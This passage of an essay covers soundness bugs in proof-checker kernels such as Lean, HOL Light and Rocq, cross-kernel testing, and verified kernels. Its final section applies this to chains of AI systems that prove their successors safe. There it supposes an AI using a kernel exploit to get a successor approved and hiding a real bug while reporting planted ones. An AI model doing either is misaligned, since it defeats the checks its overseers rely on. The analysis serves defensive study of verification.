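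OpenAI's internal models generated Daniel Selsam's exploit of the same bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* explains that this exploit recovered the data through the structure's recursor instead of reading a field directly. An old official kernel accepted both exploits. The arena entry still-nanoda, apparently an older copy of nanoda, accepted the field-reading exploit but rejected Selsam's. Whether an attack passes a second kernel can therefore depend on how it exploits the bug.

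### How much protection nanoda added

Four of the soundness faults in the official kernel's logic in the summer of 2026 have exploits that work from an exported certificate:

| Fault in the official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments (#14576) | Older version accepted Kumar's proof; current version rejected it | Had the same fault |
| Universe levels (#14613) | Rejected the exploit | Rejected it in a later test |
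| Equality cache (#14806) | Rejected the exploits | Rejected one in a later test |
| `is_prop` (#14807) | Accepted one exploit | Developers believe it was unaffected |

The later tests of lean4lean may have used a version that its developers had already repaired. The evidence for nanoda is stronger because, in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-imax-prop"*, still-nanoda also rejected the exploit of the universe-level fault.

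An up-to-date nanoda thus stopped the known exploits of three of the four faults. If nanoda misses the exploits of a quarter of the official kernel's exploitable faults, adding it reduces a 5% risk to 1.25%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the remaining risk is five times the 0.25% expected if the two kernels failed independently. Four cases are far too few to estimate the share that nanoda misses reliably, and the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 80%.

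An attacker who knows which kernels the recipient uses can also do better than the average by writing several exploits for each fault and testing them privately against all the kernels.

Lean4lean's results complicate the usual advice to choose the most independent kernel. Although it is a port and shared the Collatz bug, it is probably the only one of the three kernels that would have caught the `is_prop` exploit. Porting involves some rewriting, during which a programmer may fix a mistake or handle a case differently without noticing.

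### What the Lean Kernel Arena tests

Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs every checker on the same set of certificates, in January 2026. By 25 February it had five checkers, including a small one by Breitner, who offered a drink to anyone who found a flaw in it. By late November the site listed 36 entries in 14 programming languages, including COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX.

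The arena tests checkers on 97 invalid proofs that they must reject (up from 49 in June), 150 valid proofs that they should accept, and 30 corner cases with no agreed answer. The largest valid proof is all of Mathlib, at 5.9 gigabytes. Some of the invalid proofs come from real attacks, including Kumar's and those from OpenAI. Anthony Wang found another with the help of an AI system called Aristotle. A checker may decline a test that needs a feature it lacks, and the arena counts crashes and timeouts as declining.

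Fifteen entries, including official version 4.35.0, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Twelve others accepted none of them but declined at least one. The remaining nine accepted at least one.

The mistakes of those nine overlap. Six of them accepted the same invalid proof, which concerns recursion rules for nested types. Between them, the six use Rust, C++, Lean, Fortran and a language called Vow, so using different languages did not prevent the joint failure. They probably come from four projects, since two pairs have nearly identical names. Taking the less reliable entry from each pair, the four projects accepted 6, 2, 3 and 5 of the 97 invalid proofs. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that all four would accept the same proof is about

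97 × (6/97) × (2/97) × (3/97) × (5/97),

or 1 in 5,000. This figure is rough, because the tests target known weak spots and the overlap stands out only in hindsight. Still, it points the same way as Knight and Leveson's result. The three main kernels all rejected this proof.

There are also fewer separate kernels than entries. Kefir and kefir-wasm are the same version of the same code, built for different platforms. Sonanoda, which the arena tested in June, was an experimental copy of nanoda that skipped some comparisons to save time. Running ten kernels this closely related would protect a recipient little more than running one.

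A perfect score is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because developers can see the tests and fix their checkers until they pass. Any remaining faults are ones the tests miss, and all the checkers may share them. The arena also covers only checkers that read exported certificates. Jason Rute suggested a version that would test comparator and similar tools from start to finish, including attacks on files, but Breitner preferred to limit the arena to one part of the problem.

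### Has any false proof passed every kernel?

No publicly known false proof has passed the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean while all three were current. The `is_prop` exploit came closest. It passed two of them, but the third was probably not vulnerable. Strictly speaking, de Moura's March claim that an attacker must defeat every kernel the recipient runs still holds.

The claim was reassuring mainly because it suggested that such a joint failure is very unlikely, but events in the summer of 2026 made that much less convincing. Within about a month, one exploit combined different faults in two kernels, a copied fault turned up in the third, and another exploit got past the latest versions of two kernels. In response to the Collatz bug, the Lean Language Reference promised investment in more testing and more independent kernels. The arena has grown quickly since, but two kernels, each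 built independently using a full written specification, would probably help more than another dozen that follow the existing code.

The claim also assumes that people take every rejection seriously, which is harder when kernels reject valid proofs. In late November, lean4lean rejected seven of the arena's valid proofs. One was a 1.5-gigabyte certificate, named for the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, that the official kernel and nanoda both accepted. If people get used to overruling lean4lean when the other two kernels agree, an attacker needs to fool only those two.

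A certificate is a file, so anyone who keeps it can check it again with kernels that did not exist when the prover wrote it. Brossard advised organizations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired kernel. A false proof that passes today may therefore be caught later, as people fix old kernels and write new ones. Rechecking helps with a theorem in a mathematics library, which people can withdraw, but it helps much less if someone has already acted on the proof, for example by running a program that it wrongly certified as safe.

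## Machine-checked proofs that a kernel is correct

Bug searches and extra kernels make it harder to get a false proof accepted, but they can't show that no such proof exists. A proof about the kernel can, because it covers every possible input. A verified kernel has a machine-checked proof that its code accepts only valid proofs. HOL Light's logic has had a verified kernel since 2022. The corresponding projects for Rocq and Lean are less complete and do not cover some of the code in which AI systems found bugs in 2026.

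### The four parts of the proof

A full correctness proof consists of:

1. A semantics for the logic, which defines what each statement means. In HOL Light's logic, every type stands for a non-empty set. The type of truth values stands for {true, false}, and A → B stands for the set of all functions from A to B. A statement is valid if it is true under every interpretation that satisfies the current axioms and definitions.
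2. A proof that the rules are sound, so that they derive only valid statements from valid ones. For example, one rule takes f = g and x = y and returns f(x) = g(y). This is sound because equal functions give equal values for equal arguments.
3. A proof that the kernel's code follows the rules, so that it never produces a theorem the rules could not.
4. A proof that compilation preserves this, so that the machine code produces only theorems the source code could.

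If the machine code outputs a statement as a theorem, then the source code can produce it, the rules derive it, and it is valid. A mistake in any part means this no longer follows. The mistake in HOL's first rules for definitions was in part 2, and Lean's missing check of July 2026 was a mistake in part 3. Part 4 rules out disagreements between compiled code and its definition, such as the one Trail of Bits found in Lean's string function.

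### Harrison's proof and Gödel's limit

HOL Light's kernel was an obvious place to start because it is short. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, counted about 400 lines of OCaml. He set out to prove, inside HOL Light itself, that the logic is correct and that the code implements it. He fully verified a detailed but imperfect model of the kernel that left out the rules for definitions.

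HOL Light cannot prove its own soundness, although this may look like such a proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that can do basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If such a system proved that its kernel, which implements all its rules, accepts only valid statements, it would also have proved its own consistency, because `False` is not valid and so could not be derived from those rules.

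Harrison therefore gave two proofs. *HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) describes them and refines them for a closely related logic. The first proof leaves out the axiom of infinity. The remaining rules hold in a model that contains a single individual. The model has 2 truth values, 2² = 4 functions from truth values to truth values, 2⁴ = 16 functions from those to truth values, and so on, so every type is finite. The rules derive only statements that are true in this model, so they cannot derive `False` and are consistent. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because full HOL Light is used to prove the consistency of a weaker logic that cannot do arithmetic.

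The second proof includes the axiom of infinity, which states that some function from individuals to individuals never gives two individuals the same value but misses at least one individual. Adding 1 is such a function on the natural numbers, since it never gives 0. No finite set has such a function, so finite models no longer work. A standard model must fit the natural numbers, all sets of natural numbers, all sets of those sets and so on into a single type. Plain higher-order logic cannot prove that any of its types is that large, so Harrison added an axiom that one is.

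The added assumption is modest by mathematicians' standards. In Benzmüller and Kirchner's model, the set for each type is within finitely many power-set steps of the natural numbers. Zermelo's set theory, which is weaker than the standard one, already provides sets of that size.

Gödel's limit does not help an attacker much. Standard set theory proves that HOL's rules are consistent, so a prover that derived a contradiction from them would also have found one in set theory. The limit does not apply to parts 3 and 4, because proving that code follows the rules does not imply that the rules are consistent. As far as anyone knows, Lean's kernel bugs of summer 2026 were errors in code, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a proof that such errors are absent.

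### Candle: from the logic to machine code

Harrison's proof did not cover the OCaml program around the kernel. In a 2012 mailing-list discussion started by Schmalz, Mark Adams pointed out that the proof addressed only faults in the kernel's logic. Adams could prove `False` in HOL Light with about five lines of ML and leave no trace. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes two weaknesses of this kind. Only OCaml's type system stops users from constructing theorems directly, and an OCaml feature called object magic defeats it. OCaml also let programs alter a string after creating it, so a user could edit a finished theorem to state something they had not proved.

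In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Ramana Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended Harrison's soundness proof to the rules for definitions and proved that a kernel written in CakeML follows the logic's rules. (Kumar later published the Collatz "disproof".) CakeML is a dialect of ML with a verified compiler and an exact mathematical definition of what each program does. According to the CakeML project, the compiler takes a program through eight intermediate languages and can produce machine code for six processor architectures. A mistake at any stage could change what the kernel does, so the compiler's proof has to cover every stage.

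Candle combines the verified kernel with the verified compiler. Myreen (2024), in *Fast Evaluation in HOL*, traces the project to a 2011 conference where, after a talk on a verified runtime for Milawa, a self-verifying prover, Freek Wiedijk asked whether the researchers could do the same for HOL Light. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022), in *Candle*, presented the resulting system, a verified clone of HOL Light that accepts the same variant of OCaml syntax. Their main theorem is that every fact the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic.

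This theorem covers hostile code running alongside the kernel. Candle users can type any ML program at a prompt, and Candle compiles it with its built-in CakeML compiler and runs it. Proving each kernel function correct would not have been enough, because a user's program might forge a theorem without calling any of those functions.

The proof therefore relies on an invariant, a property that stays true at every step. The invariant is that every theorem value in the program's memory can be derived using the rules. It holds at the start. Kernel functions preserve it because they return genuine theorems when given genuine theorems. Other code preserves it because it can copy theorems and pass them around but cannot create or alter them. So the invariant holds after any number of steps, whatever the user types. Limperg's 15-line attack on Lean, which writes a fake theorem straight into the system's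 records, has no counterpart in Candle.

The theorem has one explicit mathematical assumption, which takes the place of Harrison's extra axiom. As Benzmüller and Kirchner explain, it supposes a type with a membership relation that satisfies the axioms of set theory. A user of Candle also has to trust several other things:

- **HOL4.** The researchers did all their proofs in this proof assistant, so its kernel must have been right to accept them.
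- **The processor.** It must behave as the formal model of its machine code prescribes. Myreen (2021) reports that some CakeML programs have proofs that extend to the hardware, but Candle's theorem stops at machine code.
- **The operating system.** CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists Linux and a C compiler among the requirements. The C code that connects Candle to Linux is outside the proof.
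- **The reader.** Someone still has to check that the exported statement, with its definitions and axioms, means what it appears to mean.

Verification can also make a larger kernel less risky. In 2023 Abrahamsson and Myreen added a function for fast computation to Candle's kernel and extended the soundness proof to cover it. They reported that some calculations became several orders of magnitude faster. A participant in the Hacker News discussion of small kernels proposed much the same compromise.

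### MetaRocq

Rocq's logic is harder to verify because its kernel does much more. An early success dealt with a smaller logic, the calculus of constructions, which has no inductive types. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) reports that Barras and Werner certified an entire proof assistant for it in 1997. Working in Coq, they proved normalization, meaning that every computation in the logic terminates.

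For Rocq's full logic, normalization implies consistency. If `False` had a proof that used no axioms, fully evaluating that proof would produce one built with a constructor of `False`, but `False` has no constructors. Rocq cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it cannot prove that its full logic normalizes. MetaRocq, the project to verify a Rocq type checker in Rocq, assumes normalization.

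*Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) lists what the project has built on this assumption: a formal definition of Rocq's type theory, proofs of that theory's main properties, a type checker, and a verified procedure for erasing types and proofs from programs, an early step in compiling them. The type checker is correct and complete, so it accepts every well-typed term and no others.

MetaRocq also assumes that the guard checker for recursive functions is correct, according to the 2026 version of *Lean4Lean*. This gap is serious because two of the Rocq bugs found in Stérin's AI-directed search were in the guard checker. MetaRocq's checker also lacks template polymorphism and eta-conversion, the rule that f equals the function taking x to f(x). Without these features, it cannot yet check Rocq's standard library.

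The proof covers MetaRocq's own checker, while most users run Rocq's OCaml kernel. Even so, the work has exposed at least one bug in Rocq. The bug came to light through the seemingly obvious property that removing unused variables from the context does not affect whether two expressions are equal.

### lean4lean

Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean as a close copy of Lean's C++ kernel, hoping that proving the copy correct would also be strong evidence that the original is correct. The copy can check all of Mathlib in about 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel, but its correctness proof is unfinished.

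Carneiro has verified the main body of the type checker, including the function that computes an expression's type, the function that tests whether two expressions are equal, and two functions that simplify expressions. Given a fixed collection of definitions, if the checker assigns a type to an expression, the expression has that type under the rules of Lean's type theory. Lean's theory allows some computations to run forever, so lean4lean stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds. This limit is high enough for Mathlib and avoids the need to prove termination.

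The proof's biggest gap is in adding new definitions and theorems to the collection, which a kernel has to do every time it accepts one. The proof also doesn't cover inductive types or reading fields from structures. It depends on some unproved conjectures, including unique typing, the claim that any two types of the same expression are equal. Carneiro had published a proof of unique typing, but one of its technical lemmas turned out to be wrong.

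Even a partial proof can expose a bug. Lean stores a number with each expression to indicate which variables the expression contains, and the kernel skips some work if the number is 0, meaning none. The number had only 20 bits, and if it overflowed, Lean printed an error message and carried on with 0, so the kernel could skip work it needed to do. Carneiro found this when he could not complete a proof about one of the kernel's shortcuts, and then worked backwards to an exploit. The exploit used an expression for a universe level nested about 16.8 million deep, which made Lean treat levels 0 and 1 as equal. Tests were unlikely to include such an expression.

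Proving each function correct may not be enough. Lean4lean's specification for the equality test requires only that a "yes" answer is right, and the equality cache behind Lean's August 2026 bug met this requirement. To rule out that bug, Carneiro's proof would have to cover the code for inductive types, which relied on the test giving the same answer each time, something the specification does not require.

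### Why nested types are still hard

The kernel derives each recursor from the type and constructors that the user declares, as *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains. For a tree whose nodes each carry a list of trees, the recursor has to deal with lists as well. To prove that a property P holds for all trees, a user also needs a property Q of lists of trees, and has to show that:

- if Q holds for a list, P holds for the tree with that list of children;
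- Q holds for the empty list;
- if P holds for a tree and Q holds for a list, Q holds for the list with that tree added at the front.

The kernel introduces Q, which is not in the user's declaration, when it replaces the inner lists with an auxiliary type. It then puts ordinary lists back in the result. A correctness proof has to show that this replacement is safe for every declaration, including those that nest trees inside lists inside pairs.

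Proving this requires a specification of what the kernel should generate, and nobody has finished one for lean4lean. In the 2024 version of *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro noted that even the order of P and Q depends on the order in which the kernel visits the parts of a declaration. He would prefer a specification that allows different implementations and lets people prove each one sound. A January 2026 talk, *Nested Inductive Types for Rocq and Lean*, also criticized the current rules, arguing that neither system supports these types adequately and proposing a new positivity rule.

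Lean4lean shared the nested-type bug of July 2026, and because of this gap, the verified parts of the checker did not protect against it.

Joachim Breitner's lean-inductive-models is a step towards avoiding the general proof that the kernel handles every inductive declaration correctly. The idea is to translate each declaration into simpler types and check the translation. The tree type, for example, could become two ordinary types, one for trees and one for lists of trees. If the kernel has generated a wrong recursor for a declaration, the check should fail. Ideally, a verified kernel for a simpler logic would do the checking. Isabelle similarly builds inductive types outside its kernel.

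The tool caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits of the equality cache, according to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026). Both exploits relied on a mismatched recursor, the kind of mistake a translation into simpler types should reveal.

### Is it circular for one checker to verify another?

Candle's correctness proof depends on HOL4, whose own kernel could have a bug. This still requires less trust than using an unverified kernel, which has to be right about every file an attacker might send it. HOL4 only had to be right about one fixed proof, written by people who wanted Candle to be correct. An attacker who sends files to Candle can't influence that proof, so a bug in HOL4 alone doesn't help them.

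A fault in HOL4 could hide a fault in Candle only if the correctness proof used HOL4's fault. Honest researchers trying to prove a faulty kernel sound will normally get stuck, as Carneiro did with the overflow. They would have to exploit a fault in HOL4 by accident, at the step where they were stuck, to finish the proof.

A proof about a kernel can expose a fault even if the kernel checking the proof has the same fault. A shared fault lets a false certificate pass both kernels when each of them checks it. But when one kernel checks a proof about the other, the faulty code is the subject of the proof, and sharing the fault doesn't make a false claim about that code provable by ordinary steps. For example, Carneiro's overflow bug came to light when a proof about lean4lean failed, even though Lean, which was checking the proof, had the same bug.

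A correctness proof is more likely to be invalid if its author is hostile. Suppose HOL4 has a 5% chance of containing an exploitable fault, and an honest author has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using such a fault by accident. The chance that the correctness proof is invalid for this reason is then 1 in 20,000. An adversarial prover would look for the fault deliberately, so the chance could approach 5%. Rechecking the correctness proof with other kernels lowers the risk in both cases, and people need to do it only once for each version.

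A false assumption can hide a fault more easily than a kernel bug can. After Lean's developers fixed the overflow, lean4lean's proof still assumed that the stored number is always exact. But Lean can prove that the number is always below 2²⁰, which contradicts the assumption for any expression whose exact value would be larger. Carneiro acknowledges that the assumption is unsound. Until someone removes it, a prover asked to complete the verification could use the contradiction to "prove" whatever remained. A list of the proof's axioms would include the assumption but wouldn't show that it is false.

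### Which layers an attacker loses

A completed proof removes a layer from the attacker's choice altogether, as long as its assumptions hold. The three projects differ greatly in how many layers they remove:

| Layer | Candle | MetaRocq | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the logic | Proved sound, given a set-theoretic assumption | Main properties proved, given normalization | Soundness not yet formalized |
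| Kernel code | Proved | Proved for its own checker, except the guard checker | Partly proved, without inductive types or new definitions |
| Hostile code beside the kernel | Proved harmless | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compiler and runtime | Proved | Only erasure proved | Not covered |
| Operating system and processor | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Meaning of the statement | Needs a reader | Needs a reader | Needs a reader |

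Someone attacking Candle can no longer rely on a kernel bug, a metaprogram, a compiler mismatch or a memory error in the runtime. They would have to attack the operating system, the C code or the hardware, or mislead the reader about what the theorem means. A prover's skill at logic is little help with the first three, though skill at hacking might help.

The large AI-written proofs of 2026 are in Lean, however, and Candle does not check Lean's logic. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann Hypothesis proof, con-leche and con-ron, reportedly come with formal proofs of their own soundness. If those proofs cover all of Lean's inductive types and the code that actually runs, an attacker cannot exploit bugs in these checkers' code to get a false theorem accepted, as with Candle. Gödel's limit applies here too, so a proof that the checkers never accept `False` must assume something that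 Lean, if consistent, cannot prove.

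## What this implies for AI systems that verify their successors

Some researchers want to use proof checking to control AI systems. In the simplest version, each AI system designs its successor and proves that the successor meets a written specification. A fixed kernel checks the proof, and the successor runs only if the proof passes. Nobody then has to trust the system that wrote the proof or understand how the successor works.

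### The proposal

*Provably safe systems*, a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, contains most of this plan. They want powerful hardware to refuse any program that arrives without a proof that it obeys the hardware's rules. AI systems may write the program and the proof, "but not the proof-checker", and people keep control of the specification. To show how short a checker can be, they cite a 300-line Metamath verifier in Python. They do not work through a series of successors, but the rule would cover each one because a successor is a program.

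*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides the work among three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. It rates level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the checker. It also suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down.

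Both plans need a kernel that is right on every input. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AI "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem", which is true only if the checker has no soundness bug. Dalrymple and colleagues would have a limited system write the proofs, which would also make attacks on the kernel less likely. The system would study only mathematics and computer science, act only through a theorem prover, and have roughly the ability of a human expert. But it may be too weak to prove much about a far more capable successor. If each generation instead writes the proof for the next, the same kernel has to check proofs from increasingly capable systems.

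Older objections concern whether anyone could find such proofs. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several, including the intuition that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. The AI-written proofs of 2026 weaken this objection, since Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem alone has 13 million lines. But "this AI system is safe" is much harder to state precisely than Fermat's Last Theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves think neural networks are too messy to verify easily. They would have AI translate what a network has learned into an ordinary program, and verify that program.

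Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, returned to the subject after the summer's kernel bugs. They agree that only a proof can assure safety, but they list four things that any such proof takes for granted:

- the verifier accepts only valid proofs;
- the theory behind the proofs is consistent;
- the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by it;
- the mathematical model matches the system that people actually run.

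They add that nobody has a certificate showing that Lean's current kernel accepts only valid proofs.

A system that has passed verification may still have a reason to attack the kernel, depending on the specification. Suppose the specification requires only that the system never overwrite a certain file. The system can meet this requirement and still use a kernel exploit to get its successor approved.

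### One fault and many generations

Suppose each system in a chain verifies the next, and each verification has an independent 1% chance of failing. A chain of ten verifications holds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and a chain of a hundred holds with probability of about 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ, for a world model whose probability of being wrong at each of n steps is at most ε.

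Every generation faces the same kernel, so kernel faults don't follow this formula. A chain of any length is safe from this kind of failure if the kernel has no soundness bug. A soundness bug does no harm until some generation can find it, but every certificate from then on is suspect.

Suppose a kernel contains one bug, which the first generation of AI systems would need a million hours of computing to find on average. Each later generation searches ten times as fast as the one before, and every generation spends 1,000 hours searching. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, a generation that needs M hours on average to find the bug will find it with probability 1 − e^(−1000/M).

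| Generation | Average hours to find the bug | Chance this generation finds it | Chance nobody has found it yet | Chain with independent 1% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1% | 98.9% | 98% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 9.5% | 89% | 97% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 63% | 33% | 96% |
| 5 | 100 | 99.995% | under 0.01% | 95% |

For two generations the fixed kernel looks slightly better than the chain with independent failures. By the fifth generation someone has almost certainly found the bug. The early results are little help in predicting this, since a sound kernel would also go two generations without an exploit.

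Nobody knows at the start whether the kernel has a bug. In the earlier Poisson model, the lowest density, 0.1 soundness bugs per 1,000 lines, gives a 5,000-line kernel a 61% chance of having none and a 500-line kernel a 95% chance. If later generations can find any bug there is, these are also the chances that the chain never becomes vulnerable, whether it has ten generations or a thousand. Over a hundred steps, even the larger kernel does better than independent 1% failures. (This density looks too optimistic for Lean, though it may be right for HOL Light.)

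However, a kernel exploit has worse consequences than an independent error. If an independent error lets one bad system through, the kernel still checks the next certificate properly, as long as the bad system can't interfere with the checking. But a system that knows a kernel exploit can get any successor approved and pass the exploit on.

### What the remedies cost

People could respond to this risk in several ways:

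| Remedy | Main cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Search for bugs with the current system before starting its successor | A large amount of computing for every generation | The current system reports what it finds, and with enough time could find whatever its successor could |
| Recheck archived certificates after every kernel fix | Storage and some computing | Someone has found the bug, the archive is intact, and people can still shut down a bad successor |
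| Require several kernels to accept | Separate development teams, and delays when a kernel rejects a valid proof | No single certificate can exploit all of them |
| Freeze a verified kernel | Much expert work beforehand, and no new features afterwards | The correctness proof is valid and covers everything that runs |

In the example, generation 3 needs 10,000 hours on average to find the bug. If people trust generation 3 and have it search for 30,000 hours before they start generation 4, it has a 95% chance of finding the bug. Generation 2 would need 300,000 hours for the same chance.

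This search might miss a harder bug that generation 4 could still find. Let x be 1,000 hours divided by generation 4's average search time for the bug. Generation 3 misses the bug in its 30,000 hours with probability e^(−3x), and generation 4 then finds it in 1,000 hours with probability 1 − e^(−x). The risk from any one bug is the product of these probabilities. However hard the bug is to find, this risk is at most (3/4)³ × 1/4, or about 10.5%, which it reaches when e^(−x) = 3/4. If generation 3 searches for a million hours instead, the maximum falls to about 0.4%. To keep the risk low, the current system has to search for far longer than its successor will, which is practical only if the successor's search time is short.

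This calculation assumes that the successor is faster but otherwise searches in the same way. If it can find a kind of bug that the current system would never find, giving the current system extra hours doesn't help. Kang and Kim prove that, for a broad class of safety properties, any program that tests for violations and eventually gives up will miss a violation in infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the AI that proposes the tests. An unsuccessful search is therefore never a proof that a kernel is sound, though this result doesn't rule out proving a particular kernel sound in another way.

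The current system also has to be honest about what it finds. People can test this by planting bugs in a copy of the kernel and seeing whether the system reports them. But a system that can tell which bugs were planted could report those and hide a real one.

Rechecking old certificates takes much less computation. Nanoda used at most about 37 hours of processor time on the Riemann Hypothesis certificate, so rechecking a hundred certificates of that size would take at most about 3,700 hours. People should keep the archive where no successor can alter it. They also have to make sure the repaired kernel actually runs again on each certificate. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an operating system could save time by keeping a record of which proofs it has checked. After a kernel fix, people would have to delete that record, or the system would still accept old false certificates.

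If the recheck shows that generation 4's certificate was false, generation 5's may still be good, because the kernel checks each certificate separately. But generation 4 may also have searched the kernel for bugs or helped write the specification for generation 5, and people would need to redo that work. The bigger weakness of rechecking is that generation 4 will have been running with a false certificate until the recheck.

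A second kernel slows the attacker down if fooling both takes more work than fooling one. In the example, each generation is ten times faster, so a measure that makes an exploit 100 times harder to find delays it by two generations. If both kernels have the same bug, the delay may be close to zero. If no certificate can fool both, the protection is permanent, but establishing this requires a proof about the kernels.

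Freezing a verified kernel is the only remedy that stays just as protective as provers improve. Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, is the closest to the kernel this would require. The best time to freeze the kernel is early, while people or fairly weak systems are still writing its correctness proof, because a strong adversarial prover could corrupt that proof. The frozen kernel would still depend on the hardware and operating system beneath it, which people will eventually have to replace.

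Rechecking takes so little effort that there is little reason to skip it, and searching with the current system is useful as long as successors are only moderately stronger. Neither is enough for a chain whose later systems are far stronger than the first, which requires a kernel that has been proved correct.

### Changing the checker: Milawa

A fixed kernel may become inconvenient, because a better checker could accept larger proof steps, which would make certificates shorter and checks faster. To replace the kernel safely, someone has to prove that the new one is as trustworthy as the old, and the old one has to check that proof.

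Jared Davis built Milawa, a system that does this, for his 2009 dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*. Its Level 1 checker is simple enough for people to judge by reading it, and it accepts only the most primitive steps. These include instantiation, which replaces a variable with an expression, and cut, which takes "A or B" and "not A or C" and returns "B or C". Level 2 also accepts some larger steps, and each later level accepts more.

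For example, a later checker could have a rule that accepts a whole chain of implications in one step. Level 1 has to join the implications with cuts. "A implies B" means the same as "not A or B", so one cut can join "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C", and a chain of 25 implications takes 24 cuts. Before anyone uses the later checker, they have to prove that whenever it accepts a formula, a Level 1 proof of the same formula exists. For the new rule, the proof is by induction on the length of the chain. One implication needs no cuts, and if Level 1 can join n implications, one more cut joins n + 1.

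Moore points out in *Milawa* that nobody has to write out the long Level 1 proof afterwards. Davis proved that it always exists, and the trusted checker confirmed his argument. On the website Kookamara, Davis describes the series as checker A verifying B, B verifying C, and so on, each accepting only formulas that A accepts. The last checker is a full theorem prover, which searches for proofs using assumptions, calculation and rewrite rules. Davis used it to find the soundness proofs for the earlier checkers and write them out in a form A could check. These proofs cover about 13,000 theorems and take up 8 gigabytes.

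Level 1 still has to be right. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Myreen and Davis) proves in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel's 2,000 lines of Lisp follow it. The paper combines this with an earlier proof about the Lisp system the kernel runs on, down to its machine code.

In a chain of AI systems, the step that replaces the checker is an especially valuable target. If Level 1 has a soundness bug, an adversarial prover could use it once to "prove" that a bad new checker is sound. The new checker could then accept anything, even after Level 1 was repaired. After any fix, people would therefore have to recheck the proofs behind each change of checker, starting with the earliest, before rechecking anything else.

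Milawa's rule also stops a successor from adopting a stronger logic, because no later checker may prove a formula that Level 1 couldn't. This restriction hardly matters for most engineering, but it becomes important if the aim is for AI systems to improve every part of themselves, including the principles they reason with.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty for AI systems that rely on proof to trust their successors. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarizes the setting, an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action meets some condition, and one possible action is building another agent.

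Suppose agents A and B both use a theory T, and each acts only when T proves that the action is safe. A wants to build B but cannot predict everything B will do, particularly if B is more intelligent. A therefore needs a general guarantee that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that this is harder than approving a particular decision of B's, because A has to affirm in advance that every such judgement B might make is correct.

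Löb's theorem rules out this guarantee if T is consistent and includes basic arithmetic. According to the theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add the assumption "φ is false" to T, and call the result T′. Then T′ proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T′ were inconsistent, T would prove φ. So in proving that T does not prove φ, T′ proves its own consistency.
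4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So T′ is inconsistent, and T proves φ.

A can therefore prove that its successor B reasons reliably only about actions that A can already prove safe, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable agent. A could instead give B a weaker theory that A's own theory, T, can prove sound. But B would have to give its own successor a still weaker theory, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

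There are several ways around the obstacle. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and presents two logics that avoid this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches results for agents that maximize expected utility.

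A fixed kernel is a simpler way to avoid this obstacle. A proves only that B's program meets the specification, not that T is reliable, and submits the proof to the kernel. B later does the same for its successor. The people who set up the chain decide to trust T and the kernel before the first system runs. *Paradoxes of rational agency* similarly considers limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. The obstacle returns when the specification for B also covers everything B's successors will do, because A then has to reason about proofs that nobody has written yet.

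### Reflection in HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, examine this case using an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. In the simple design, the system accepts an update only if the update comes with a proof that it behaves safely until the next replacement, and a direct code comparison shows that the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is unchanged or has been removed.

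To verify this design, people have to establish that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that everything its logic proves is true. They need to do this only once, because every later version uses the same checker. This is the case in which a fixed kernel avoids the Löbian obstacle.

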